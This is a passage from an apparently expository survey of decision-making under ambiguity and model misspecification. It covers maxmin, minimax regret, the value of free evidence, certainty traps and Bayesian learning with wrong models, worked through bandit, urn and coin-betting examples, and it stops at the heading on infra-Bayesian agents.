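All of these criteria require someone to choose a number, and the machine example shows that this number can determine the decision. Hansen and Sargent observe that the axioms do not fix the cost function, just as the axioms of expected utility do not fix anyone's utility function.

The number's meaning can also depend on the units. If the machine earned 5 per period and the offer were 22.5, only the scale of the choice would change. But a coefficient of 0.2 would act like a coefficient of 1 at the original scale, and the owner would sell. The meaning of tail shares and percentiles does not depend on the units.

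If the coefficient represents a taste, one could try to measure it from choices. Suppose a person values a bet on red in Ellsberg's unknown urn as much as a bet with a known 45 per cent chance of winning, and winning has a utility of 1. If they think the chance of red is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3, the exponential model gives $k$ of about 3.8. If they think the urn is equally likely to be all red or all black, $k$ is about 0.4. So one cannot separate the belief from the attitude to ambiguity using a single choice, although separating them was the main argument for the smooth model. Bets on the urn's contents would help where they are available. *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (2026) treats as open the more general problem of when an observer can tell a change in beliefs over overlapping models from a change in attitude to ambiguity.

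Another approach uses the available data to limit how much misspecification a decision maker should worry about. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent measure this with statistical detection theory in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, and Hansen and Sargent use *detection error probabilities* in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*. The designer finds the worst-case model implied by a given level of caution, then calculates how often a likelihood test would confuse it with the reference model on a sample as large as the available data. If the test would rarely confuse the two, the decision maker is guarding against a misspecification it would probably have noticed already.

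For example, take a reference breakdown rate of 0.10 and an alternative of 0.15. A test that picks the more likely rate is wrong about 22 per cent of the time with 100 periods of records and about 6 per cent with 400, averaged over the two cases. An owner who worries only about alternatives with an error rate above 10 per cent would therefore guard against 0.15 at first and later drop it. This owner would keep the machine after a little over 500 periods.

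This method bases the degree of caution on evidence and works in any units, but the 10 per cent threshold is still a choice, like the re-evaluation parameter in Epstein and Schneider's model. The threshold also does not depend on the stakes. Two alternatives may be equally hard to detect even if one would leave the owner with a few repairs and the other would destroy the whole business. The worst-case calculation includes those losses when it selects the alternative, but the designer may reasonably tolerate a different error rate for each.

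## Whether a cautious agent gathers information

The machine's owner received breakdown records without doing anything to get them. Other agents have to decide whether to look for evidence, and often they can get it only by taking the action they are unsure about. A Bayesian never refuses free evidence and will sometimes give something up to get more. A maxmin agent may refuse either kind of evidence, and this is the second point of dispute between the two approaches.

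### Why free evidence never hurts a Bayesian

In 1967, I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it decides. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 article by Janina Hosiasson.

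The proof takes one line. Let $e$ stand for a possible result of the observation and $a$ for an action. Then

$$\max_a \sum_e p(e)\,\mathbb{E}[u(a)\mid e]\;\le\;\sum_e p(e)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)\mid e].$$

The left side is the value of choosing now, because averaging an action's value over the possible results gives its current value. The right side is the value of seeing the result first and then taking the best action for it. An agent that sees the result can still take the same action whatever it is, so the right side cannot be smaller.

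In the two-arm problem, an agent with one pull left takes the safe arm, worth 0.5. If it could first watch someone else pull the unknown arm once, it would switch to it after a success, and the value of its pull would rise to $0.45\times0.589+0.55\times0.5=0.54$.

The theorem assumes that gathering information uses no resources and does not change the actions' payoffs. It also relies on today's expected value being an average of tomorrow's possible expected values. Worst-case values need not have this property.

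### When every result makes matters worse

Suppose two thirds of patients with a disease respond only to drug A and the rest only to drug B. A free test comes back positive or negative, but nobody knows how the result relates to which drug works. A doctor who skips the test prescribes A, which works with probability 2/3. After either result, the chance that A works could be anything from 0 to 1, since the patients with that result might all need A or all need B. A doctor who guards against the worst case then picks a drug by coin toss, and it works with probability 1/2.

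Statisticians call this *dilation*, meaning that every possible result widens the range of probabilities. The doctor knows in advance that either test result will upset the plan, whereas in the three-colour urn only one of the two announcements did. If the doctor cannot commit to ignoring the result, it is worth giving up as much as a sixth of the value of a cure to avoid seeing it.

Dilation does this kind of harm only if it widens the range of possible response rates enough to change the decision. Suppose half the patients test positive, and their response rate to A is within 0.1 of 2/3. Whichever result a patient gets, the rate is then between 0.57 and 0.77, and the doctor still prescribes A. If the margin is 0.2, the range is 0.47 to 0.87, and the doctor goes back to tossing a coin.

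Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, use an abstract version of the example with the same 2/3, in which a bookie picks the least favourable distribution in the set. The agent should ignore the signal if the bookie has to pick before it arrives, but condition on it if the bookie picks afterwards, even though that means tossing a coin. On this account the agent is not inconsistent, but it has to know which game it is in. The doctor seems to be in the first, because the relation between test and disease was settled before the patient came in. *When Ignorance is Bliss*, an earlier paper by Grünwald and Halpern, points out that ignoring the signal in such a case does much better than conditioning on it when one outcome is very likely. If 95 per cent of patients responded to A, a doctor who conditioned on the test result would still toss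 a coin instead of choosing A.

*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not hold for imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision theories for them. It identifies how an agent resolves a sequence of choices as the likely source of controversy.

More accurate data can even make a fixed choice look worse. In an example from *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, a policy's effect in a study population is −2 or 2, with equal probability, and its effect in the target population may differ from that by up to 1. The decision maker believes that the target effect is zero on average. Before she sees the data, the worst-case expected loss from approving the policy regardless of the result is zero. If she instead takes the worst case separately after each result, the average loss is $2p-1$, where $p$ is the accuracy of the data, so it rises from 0 for useless data to 1 for perfect data.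 The separate worst cases are together inconsistent with her belief that the target effect averages zero.

However, she should not avoid the data, because approving only after a favourable result is worth at least $(2p-1)/2$, which rises with accuracy. The paper recommends deciding result by result only when combining the separate worst cases always gives a belief in the original set. Under that condition, it extends David Blackwell's classical theorem that more informative data are never worse. Her belief about the average violates the condition, as does the doctor's knowledge that A works for two thirds of all patients.

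### What rectangular sets change

If the set is rectangular, so that the worst case can be taken step by step, a version of Good's inequality holds again. Let $m$ be the least favourable probabilities for the results and $q$ the least favourable beliefs after each one:

$$\max_a \min_m \sum_e m(e)\min_q \mathbb{E}_q[u(a)\mid e]\;\le\;\min_m \sum_e m(e)\max_a \min_q \mathbb{E}_q[u(a)\mid e].$$

The agent therefore never gives anything up to avoid evidence that its set allows for. But the doctor's enlarged set includes the possibility that A fails whichever result the test gives, so prescribing A has a worst-case value of 0, and the best option is a coin toss with or without the test. The doctor is now willing to see the result, but only because the enlarged set no longer reflects the fact that A works for two thirds of patients.

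Rectangularity does not guarantee that the agent will pay for evidence. In *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency*, Epstein and Ji (2017) study an agent in Ellsberg's two-urn problem that can postpone its bet. While it waits, it pays a cost per unit of time to watch a noisy signal that drifts at a rate equal to the share of red balls in the unknown urn. If ambiguity is above a threshold, the agent bets on the known urn without watching the signal at all. Below the threshold, more ambiguity makes it watch for longer, because it needs stronger evidence before it will bet on a colour in the unknown urn. Once it starts watching, it never bets on the known urn. This is because it starts with evidence that favours neither colour, which is as far as it can be from a decision, so if watching is worth the cost then, it is still worth the cost whenever the evidence returns to balance.

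Epstein and Ji also studied a statistician who has to choose between two hypotheses and can keep sampling at a cost. If a Bayesian would stop under every prior in the set, the cautious statistician should stop too. But it can also be right for the cautious statistician to stop when a Bayesian would continue under every prior. This is because a Bayesian uses the same prior for every later decision, while the cautious statistician allows the least favourable prior to differ from one decision to the next. Running the analysis separately under each prior therefore overstates how much sampling a robust approach calls for.

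### A set that never shrinks

In the two-arm problem, a maxmin agent can refuse to learn for a reason unrelated to dilation. The safe arm pays with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.2 or 0.7. If the agent has both models in its set, the worst case for any plan that tries the unknown arm is that the arm pays with probability 0.2, so each pull lowers the chance of a payoff by 0.3. The agent therefore never tries it, and because the safe arm gives no evidence about the unknown one, the set of models never changes.

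If the 0.7 model is correct, the agent's regret is 0.2 per period, or $0.2N$ over $N$ periods. A longer horizon does not help, although a Bayesian who thinks the models equally likely tries the arm even with only three pulls left, and posterior sampling tries it half the time from the first pull. Epstein and Schneider's re-evaluation parameter makes no difference, because the agent has no data it could use to reject a theory. Commitment would not change anything either, because the agent is already following the plan it judged best at the outset.

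The agent would not give up any reward even to find out which arm it has, because in the worst case the arm is the 0.2 one, and the agent would still earn 0.5 a pull from the safe arm, as it does now.

An agent with a narrower set of priors can choose to learn. Suppose every prior gives a probability of at least $w$ that the unknown arm is the 0.7 one. The prior that gives exactly $w$ is then the least favourable, before and after any evidence, so the agent acts exactly like a Bayesian who holds it. Over 100 periods, the agent could pull the unknown arm five times and stay with it if at least three pulls pay. Compared with always taking the safe arm, this plan gains 16.9 if the unknown arm is the 0.7 one and loses 3.2 if it is the 0.2 one, so it is worth following whenever $w$ is above about 0.16. When the agent fails to learn, it is therefore because its set includes priors that rule out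 the 0.7 arm, or nearly do.

Caro and Das Gupta (2015) and Li (2019) studied more general bandits with multiple priors. According to Epstein and Ji, both papers assume maxmin agents that keep to their plans, and both examine whether a form of the Gittins index exists. Such an index would score each arm separately, and pulling the arm with the highest score would be optimal.

### Certainty traps

Maxmin is an extreme case, so it matters whether milder caution also discourages experiments. Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases*, examined an agent that uses the smooth ambiguity criterion and updates its prior by Bayes' rule. The agent foresees its own changes of mind and chooses only plans it will carry out.

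The main example is an urn in which a third of the balls are black and the rest are yellow or green. The agent bets on black or yellow each period and learns only whether it won. It thinks the share of yellow balls is equally likely to be 0, 1/3 or 2/3. Black and yellow therefore have the same average chance of winning, but only a bet on yellow gives the agent information about the share of yellow balls.

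An ambiguity-neutral agent loses nothing on average by trying yellow, so it will try it if it cares about the future at all. With the exponential form of the criterion, a cautious agent values the first bet on yellow below 1/3. Suppose it plans to try yellow once, stay with it after a win and return to black for good after a loss. This plan beats always betting on black only if the discount factor is above about 0.35 when the coefficient $k$ is 1, and above about 0.87 when $k$ is 10.

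If the agent never bets on yellow, nothing it sees will ever contradict its beliefs. Battigalli and colleagues call this a *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which the agent's action is the best one given its beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict everything it observes while taking that action. When a better action exists, the agent is in a "certainty trap". Betting on yellow once may not get it out. If two thirds of the balls are yellow, the first bet on yellow still loses a third of the time, and after that loss an agent with $k=1$ and a discount factor of 0.39 returns to black permanently.

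They compare an ambiguity-averse agent with a neutral one that has the same prior. Whenever the neutral agent would choose an action with known odds, the averse one does too. Their results about the long run need two further conditions:

- Only one action has odds that the agent is unsure of.
- From some point on, the agent considers possible at least one model that agrees with the truth about everything its strategy lets it observe.

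The averse agent then settles into a self-confirming equilibrium at least as quickly as the neutral one. With probability one, if the averse agent ends up with the best action, so does the neutral agent. Both agents can settle into the same set of equilibria, so aversion changes only how likely each is to get stuck in a bad one. For agents that care only about the current period, the results also rank different degrees of aversion.

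In a typical application, a monopolist knows that 90 per cent of customers will pay a low price, but is unsure whether 80 per cent or none would pay a high one. The more the monopolist dislikes ambiguity, the more likely it is to settle permanently on the low price.

The condition that only one action is ambiguous matters. In another example from Battigalli and colleagues, an aggressive bet earns 9 on average in a good state and 1 in a bad one. A conservative bet earns 5 in the good state and 4 in the bad one, and not betting earns 4.2. The two states are equally likely, and the agent considers only the current period. An ambiguity-neutral agent bets aggressively. If the bet pays nothing, which happens 10 per cent of the time even in the good state, the agent stops betting and never learns which state it is in. A moderately ambiguity-averse agent bets conservatively, learns the state from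 the payoff, and bets aggressively from then on if the state is good. Here the less ambiguous bet is also the more informative one, a combination that Battigalli and colleagues think is rare in applications.

Battigalli and colleagues argue that an ambiguity-averse agent does little to reduce ambiguity because experimenting requires it to take the action it dislikes. Such an agent will typically pay more than an ambiguity-neutral one to learn the true model without experimenting.

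How much a cautious agent would pay for information depends on what it would do without it. Suppose an agent must bet on red or black for a prize of 1, cannot toss a coin to choose, and knows only that the chance of red is 0.2 or 0.8. A maxmin agent values each bet at 0.2, so it would pay up to 0.6 to learn the chance, compared with 0.3 for a Bayesian who gives the two possibilities equal weight. In the two-arm problem, where a safe arm is available, the maxmin agent would pay nothing, while the Bayesian would pay 0.1 per pull.

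An agent may also decline to buy information because it foresees that it won't use what it learns. In a two-period version of the urn, the chance of yellow is 5/12 or 1/4, with equal probability, and the chance of black stays at 1/3. For a small fee, the agent can bet on black and also see which colour is drawn. In advance, the best plan is to pay the fee and then bet on yellow if the ball was yellow, since the chance of another yellow ball averages 0.354. But with $k=10$, an agent that has seen a yellow ball values the bet on yellow at only 0.321, less than the 1/3 from black. The agent doesn't pay the fee because it knows it will bet on black whichever colour it sees.

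### Minimising the largest regret

Leonard Savage proposed another way to be cautious in 1951. Instead of maximising the lowest payoff, the agent minimises the largest regret. With $V(\theta)-V^\pi(\theta)$ for the regret of plan $\pi$ under model $\theta$, the *minimax regret* rule solves

$$\min_\pi \max_\theta \big[V(\theta)-V^\pi(\theta)\big].$$

This still requires no prior, but it counts a missed opportunity as a loss. The two-arm problem over 100 periods shows the difference:

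| Plan | Regret if the arm is 0.7 | Regret if the arm is 0.2 | Lowest expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the safe arm | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| Always the unknown arm | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Five trial pulls, stay after three or more wins | 3.1 | 3.2 | 46.8 |

Maxmin chooses the first plan because it guarantees 50. The trial is much better by regret, since its largest shortfall is 3.2, compared with 20 for the first plan. Over 1,000 periods, an agent that never tries the unknown arm can lose 200 relative to the best choice. If it instead tries the arm for 20 pulls and stays with it after nine or more wins, its largest regret is about 9. The agent gives up a smaller share of its possible earnings to learn about the arm when the horizon is longer.

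A well-known fault of the rule is that adding an option the agent does not choose can change its choice between the others. With a single pull and no randomising, the largest regret is 0.2 for the safe arm and 0.3 for the unknown one, so the agent takes the safe arm. Suppose a third arm is added that pays with probability 0.9 if the unknown arm's probability is 0.7, and never pays otherwise. The largest regrets are then 0.4 for the safe arm, 0.3 for the unknown arm and 0.5 for the new one, so the agent switches to the unknown arm.

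### Learning from a source of unknown quality

*Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) applies minimax regret to the interpretation of data. In the simplest case, the agent wants to know which of two equally likely states holds. It receives $n$ signals, each of which points to the true state with the same unknown probability $\pi$, somewhere between 1/2 (useless) and 1 (conclusive). Before seeing the signals, the agent chooses a rule that assigns a belief to each possible number of signals pointing to each state. Its regret is the squared difference between that belief and the belief of an "Oracle" who sees the same signals and knows $\pi$.

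A maxmin agent's worst case here is a useless source, so it would ignore the signals and keep a belief of 1/2. If the source were conclusive, that belief would have a regret of $(1-\tfrac12)^2=\tfrac14$, which is why an agent that minimises regret responds to the data.

With one signal, an agent that assigns probability $a$ to the state the signal points to has regret $(\pi-a)^2$. This is largest at one end of the range of $\pi$, where it equals $(1-a)^2$ or $(\tfrac12-a)^2$. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, so the agent chooses $a=3/4$, and its regret is at most $1/16$.

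A Bayesian would reach the same belief by thinking the source equally likely to be useless or conclusive. For two signals the corresponding probabilities are 0.59 and 0.41, which puts the belief after two matching signals at 0.79. From three signals on, Che and colleagues find that the informative source is no longer conclusive but has some intermediate precision $\pi^*$. They prove this for three signals and in the limit of large samples, and rely on numerical evidence in between. If $w$ is the weight on the informative source, the belief in state 1 after $k$ of $n$ signals point to it is

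$$a_k=\frac{w\,\pi^{*k}(1-\pi^*)^{n-k}+(1-w)\,2^{-n}}{w\big[\pi^{*k}(1-\pi^*)^{n-k}+(1-\pi^*)^k\pi^{*\,n-k}\big]+2(1-w)\,2^{-n}}.$$

In large samples, $w$ is about 0.48 and $\pi^*$ is close to $\tfrac12+0.8/\sqrt n$. The agent guards against a source just weak enough to leave the answer uncertain after $n$ signals, so the agent's largest possible regret never falls to zero, however much data it plans to collect. Che and colleagues show that the $1/\sqrt n$ rate also holds for signals with any finite number of values and for a wide class of regret measures.

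Real sources do not get worse as samples get larger. If $\pi$ is fixed above 1/2, the robust agent learns the truth, but slowly. Its mean squared error falls in proportion to $e^{-C\sqrt n}$, where $C$ is larger for better sources, while the Oracle's falls at least as fast as $e^{-Dn}$ for some positive $D$. Che and colleagues call this difference the price of robustness. For example, to cut the error from one in a thousand to one in a million, the Oracle needs roughly twice as much data and the robust agent roughly four times as much.

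The robust agent almost always infers less from the data than the Oracle in large samples, but it can infer more in small ones. For example, after a single signal from a source with $\pi=0.6$, its belief is 0.75, while the Oracle's is 0.6.

The model covers only part of the problem of gathering information, because the signals arrive whatever the agent does and the agent fixes its rule for the whole sample in advance. Che and colleagues leave signals that arrive one at a time to later work. The agent's commitment to its rule is essential. If the agent waited to see each sample and then minimised regret for that sample alone, more data would not reduce its largest regret.

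### The Bayesian reply, and trials that cannot be undone

A Bayesian can object that minimax regret is only averaging with an odd prior. In *Learning Against Nature*, that prior depends on how much data the agent expects. Under this prior, the informative source has a precision of about 0.58 if the agent expects 100 signals and 0.508 if it expects 10,000, even though a source's quality does not depend on how often someone plans to consult it. But the agent does not have to believe this prior, just as it does not have to believe the least favourable prior in maxmin.

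The Bayesian's objection to maxmin is stronger. Over 100 periods, a Bayesian would try the unknown arm at least once unless it gave the 0.7 model a probability below 0.16. An agent that refuses to try the arm because it knows nothing about it therefore acts as if it were almost sure the arm is bad.

But this argument assumes that trials risk little and are reversible. In a modified problem, a single pull of the unknown arm, if that arm is bad, also destroys the safe arm and ends all earnings. Over 100 periods, trying the unknown arm then gains 20 if it is good and loses 50 if it is bad. Both figures grow in proportion to the horizon, whereas five trial pulls in the original problem lost at most 1.5 regardless of the horizon. The bad result also has no value as information, because no decisions remain.

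If the agent cannot randomise, minimax regret now leads to the same choice as maxmin, which is to leave the arm alone, since a largest regret of 20 is better than one of 50. A Bayesian also leaves it alone unless it gives the good model a probability above 0.71. A Bayesian that wrongly puts this probability at 0.8 pulls the arm and may never get to revise its estimate, whereas in the original problem an overconfident Bayesian loses a few pulls and corrects itself. If the agent may randomise, minimax regret has it pull the arm with probability 2/7, so a designer who wants caution about a fatal action has to forbid randomising or use maxmin.

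## What happens when the models are wrong

The Bayesian agent that pulled the fatal arm had the right model among its candidates but gave it too little weight. An agent can also have no candidate that describes the environment, in which case reweighting can't fix the error. The third point of dispute is how each approach handles this kind of misspecification.

### Where a wrong posterior settles

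Suppose observations come independently from a true distribution $p^*$, while model $\theta$ gives observation $s$ the probability $\ell(s\mid\theta)$. The distance between the two is again relative entropy, $R(p^*\|\theta)=\sum_s p^*(s)\log\big(p^*(s)/\ell(s\mid\theta)\big)$. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting models, those with the lowest relative entropy, even if every model is false.

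When two models are both wrong, the odds between them grow exponentially in favour of the one closer to the true distribution, as measured by relative entropy. This follows from the law of large numbers. Each observation multiplies the odds by the ratio of the models' likelihoods, and the average logarithm of that ratio converges to the difference between their relative entropies. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) gives a modern version of the result with this exponential rate. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends the result to models with infinitely many parameters.

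If two models fit equally well, the posterior may never settle. In an example that Esponda and Pouzo take from Berk, a coin is fair but the agent thinks the chance of heads is either 0.25 or 0.75. Each heads multiplies the odds in favor of 0.75 by three, and each tails divides them by three. The agent keeps swinging between being almost sure that the chance is 0.25 and almost sure that it is 0.75.

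### Certain and losing

A model that fits the data well does not guarantee a good decision. In an example from Lanzani's *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (2025), an agent can bet on heads or tails, or stay out. A correct bet earns 1, a wrong one loses 1 and staying out earns 0. The true chance of heads is 0.6, but the agent thinks it is either 0.9 or 0.4, with equal probability.

At first the agent's average estimate of the chance of heads is 0.65, so it bets on heads, which is the best action and earns 0.2 per toss on average. But the relative entropy is 0.311 for the 0.9 model and 0.081 for the 0.4 model, mainly because tails come up much more often than they would under the 0.9 model. After six heads and four tails, the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of 0.4, and the agent has switched to tails. After 50 tosses in the same proportion, the odds are about 100,000 to 1. The agent now expects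 to earn 0.2 per toss but loses 0.2 on average, so the data have made its decisions worse.

Checking the 0.4 model's predictions against the data would reveal the problem. The model predicts about 40 heads in 100 tosses, and 60 is four standard deviations away. Bayes' rule does not include this check, because it only compares the agent's models with one another.

### When actions determine the data

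In an MDP, unlike in the coin example, the policy determines which states and actions the agent sees, and therefore which wrong model fits best. *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (2026) accounts for this by weighting the relative entropy at each state and action by how often the policy leads there. In a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, the policy is optimal for a model that best fits the data the policy generates.

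Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, worked out what Thompson sampling does with two wrong models. One of their applications is a firm that knows neither the level of demand nor how strongly demand responds to price. It has a high-demand model, which recommends a high price, and a low-demand model, which recommends a low one. Both models have the same wrong price sensitivity. The numbers below are illustrative:

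| The firm's error | Price | High-demand model predicts | Low-demand model predicts | True average demand | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underestimates price sensitivity | 6 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| | 4 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 28 |
| Overestimates price sensitivity | 6 | 12 | 4 | 9 | 54 |
| | 4 | 16 | 8 | 11 | 44 |

When the first firm charges 6, demand is closer to the low-demand model, whose best price is 4, but when it charges 4, demand is closer to the high-demand model, whose best price is 6. Dai and colleagues call this case self-defeating. The firm's beliefs never settle, and with these numbers it charges each price half the time, so its average revenue is 23 instead of 28.

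For the second firm, each price produces data that support the model recommending it. This firm eventually settles on one price permanently, and whether it earns 54 or 44 depends on early luck.

In a third case, one model fits better at both prices and the posterior converges to it. Dai and colleagues give the long-run regret in this case as zero, but that is true only if the better-fitting model recommends the better action, which it does not in Lanzani's coin example.

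A small error in a model can have a large effect. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) gives an example in which several explanations fit equally well, and an arbitrarily small misspecification changes which one the agent ends up believing.

### A wrong prior and a longer horizon

A less serious error is a prior that includes the truth but gives it the wrong weight. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, studied how much this harms Thompson sampling. They suppose that the environment comes from one prior while the agent uses another. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total variation distance between the two, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. If the mean rewards of different actions differ by at most $B$, then using the wrong prior for $H$ steps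 changes the expected total reward by at most

$$2H^2\varepsilon B.$$

The bound on the expected loss from a wrong prior grows with the square of the horizon $H$. At each step, the wrong prior changes the agent's choice with an average probability of at most $2\varepsilon$, so the probability that it changes any choice in $H$ steps is at most $2H\varepsilon$. A change can affect the rewards of the whole run, which are worth up to $BH$, so the expected loss is at most $2\varepsilon BH^2$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $B=1$, this bound is 2 for 10 steps and 50 for 50 steps, where 50 is already the most the agent could lose.

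Simchowitz and colleagues also constructed priors for which the loss is about $H^2\varepsilon/2$, so the harm can grow with the square of the horizon. Their construction requires many more actions than steps and an $\varepsilon$ much smaller than $1/H$.

Exact Bayesian planning is less sensitive to a wrong prior. The expected total reward of any fixed plan is an average over the prior, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, switching priors changes it by at most $\varepsilon H$. The best plan for the wrong prior therefore falls short of the best plan for the right one by at most $2\varepsilon H$, or 0.2 in the 10-step example. Drawing several models at a time weakens the guarantee, because the bound for Thompson sampling grows in proportion to the number of draws. This also applies to rules that draw several models to be cautious, such as Wang and Zhou's for bandits.

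Over a very long horizon, even a tiny prior probability on the truth can be enough, because the evidence eventually outweighs the prior, but the task may end before that happens. In an example from *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024), safe arms pay with probability 1/2 and a risky arm may pay with probability 3/4. The agent's prior puts probability $1/T^2$ on the higher rate, where $T$ is the number of periods. With one risky arm and 1,000 periods, the agent has at most a one in a thousand chance of ever trying it. If the risky arm does pay at the higher rate, the agent almost always misses out on 250 in expected reward.

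*Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) points out that the usual guarantees for Thompson sampling in any single environment avoid this problem by assuming a diffuse prior. In the experiments in *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026), changing the mean and variance of a normal prior barely affected regret, perhaps because a normal prior does not rule out any value.

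An agent that faces many similar tasks can estimate the prior from earlier ones. For yes-or-no rewards with independent Beta priors, halving $\varepsilon$ under Simchowitz and colleagues' guarantee takes about four times as many tasks. In a simulation with six related arms and ten pulls per task, learning only the average payoffs worked better than using a wrong prior, and learning how the payoffs were correlated worked better still.

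### Sets that miss the truth

A maxmin agent with the same two models of the coin would not bet. A bet on heads loses 0.2 per toss on average if the chance of heads is 0.4, and a bet on tails loses 0.8 if it is 0.9. The agent's worst-case guarantee holds even though neither model is true. Expected payoffs change linearly with the chance of heads, so no chance between 0.4 and 0.9, including 0.6, gives a lower expected payoff than the worse of the two models.

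If the agent's set runs from 0.7 to 0.9, it bets on heads and expects to earn at least 0.4 per toss. On average it earns 0.2 if the true chance of heads is 0.6 and loses 0.4 if it is 0.3. In general, if the truth is within a total variation distance $d$ of some distribution in the set, the expected payoff in a period can fall below the guaranteed minimum by at most $d$ times the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. The set therefore offers less protection the further it is from the truth.

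*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) classifies plain maxmin as neutral towards misspecification because it ignores distributions outside the set of models. The paper's alternative also includes those distributions, with a penalty for their distance from the set, much like Hansen and Sargent's.

Widening the set does not fully solve the problem either, because a set that contains every probability from 0 to 1 reduces each bet to its worst payoff, as with Ellsberg's urn. Bets on heads and on tails are then both worth −1, and so is a bet that wins 100 on heads and loses 1 on tails. Data that may be worthless do not help a maxmin agent, as with the signals that Che and colleagues study.

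Narrowing the set of models with data can also remove its protection. After the six heads and four tails, the 0.9 model has a tenth of the likelihood of the 0.4 model, so Epstein and Schneider's test with $\alpha=0.15$ would discard it. Like Bayesian updating, the test compares the agent's theories only with one another. The cautious agent would be left with 0.4 alone and bet on tails, as the Bayesian does. A set of likelihoods wide enough to reach 0.6 would prevent this because it does not shrink with data.

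### Errors that more data need not remove

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, distinguish two ways in which a Bayesian's expected cost can be wrong. The posterior may give the wrong weights to the models, or the models may give the wrong probabilities to outcomes. Suppose the true posterior weights are within relative entropy $\varepsilon$ of the agent's, and the true outcome probabilities are within $\delta$ of each model's. For small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the worst-case expected cost is approximately

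$$\mathbb{E}[f]+\sqrt{2\varepsilon}\;\sigma_\mu\big(\mathbb{E}[f\mid\theta]\big)+\sqrt{2\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\sigma(f\mid\theta)\big],$$

where $f$ is the cost, $\mu$ is the posterior and $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. The second term reflects *posterior sensitivity*, which depends on how much the expected cost varies between models. The third reflects *likelihood sensitivity*, which depends on how much the cost varies within each model.

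For a bet of 1 on heads, starting from a uniform prior and seeing 60 per cent heads, the two standard deviations are:

| Tosses seen | Between models | Within a model, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

Learning removes the sensitivity to the posterior but not to the likelihood. With $\delta=0.01$, doubt about the likelihood lowers the value of a bet with an expected payoff of 0.2 by about 0.14, even after 10,000 tosses.

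Likelihood sensitivity measures how exposed the agent is to an error in the model, and it is just as high when the model is exactly right. The agent can reduce it by choosing an action whose payoff varies less, such as staying out. Knowing how well the models have fitted so far helps the agent decide whether that is worthwhile.

### Letting the fit determine the caution

Lanzani's agent keeps a prior over its models and updates it by Bayes' rule, but it also suspects that every model is wrong. It values an action by

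$$\sum_\theta\mu(\theta)\,\min_p\Big\{\mathbb{E}_p[u]+\frac1k\,R(p\|\theta)\Big\},$$

which applies Hansen and Sargent's penalty to each model separately. The coefficient $k$ measures the agent's concern about misspecification, and it changes with the evidence. After $t$ observations,

$$k=\frac{1}{ct}\,\log\frac{\text{highest likelihood under any admissible distribution}}{\text{highest likelihood under the agent's own models}},$$

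where the constant $c$ determines how strongly the agent reacts to a poor fit.

In the coin example, the average log-likelihood ratio approaches 0.081, the relative entropy of the 0.4 model. The agent prefers staying out to betting on tails once $k$ exceeds 0.405, so it stops losing if $c$ is below 0.2. If 0.6 were among its models, $k$ would tend to zero and the agent would bet on heads.

Lanzani proves that this rule can achieve two goals at once. Even if the agent's models are wrong, its long-run average payoff is almost as high as it could guarantee by assuming the worst outcome. If one of the models is right or nearly right, the agent earns almost as much as it would from the best action. Rules that always react much more strongly or much more weakly fail at one of these goals in some problems. A lenient agent, whose $k$ tends to zero despite the poor fit, keeps betting on tails. A demanding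 agent divides the log-likelihood ratio by $\sqrt t$ instead of $t$, so even a tiny error eventually makes $k$ very large. If its best model gives heads a probability of 0.60 and the true probability is 0.61, it ends up refusing a favourable bet on heads.

The guarantee has two limits. The right $c$ depends on the decision problem, so the designer still has to choose it. The proof also requires that the same model fits best whatever the agent does. This excludes bandits, where certainty traps can arise.

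The agent's caution may also never settle. In Lanzani's main application, a central bank's models leave out how an aggressive monetary policy makes inflation more variable. The models fit the results of a conservative policy well, so the bank's concern falls and it switches to an aggressive one. The unexplained swings in inflation then raise its concern, and it returns to the conservative policy.

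More concern that a model is wrong does not always reduce the damage from it. In one of Lanzani's examples, a buyer bids too little because he overlooks that sellers of better goods ask for higher prices. The model's poor fit makes him more cautious, which makes taking part in the market even less attractive.

Formenti studies games in which players can remain concerned that their models are wrong even when their beliefs about their opponents are correct. A *self-confirming equilibrium under model misspecification* is like the self-confirming equilibrium described earlier, except that each player also guards against the possibility that all of their conjectures are wrong. Some Nash equilibria do not meet this definition. A player who randomises between two actions must be indifferent between them, but concern about misspecification can break the tie in favour of the action whose payoff depends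 less on what the opponents do. Better feedback can only shrink the set of equilibria, while greater aversion to uncertainty has no consistent effect on it.

### Infra-Bayesian agents

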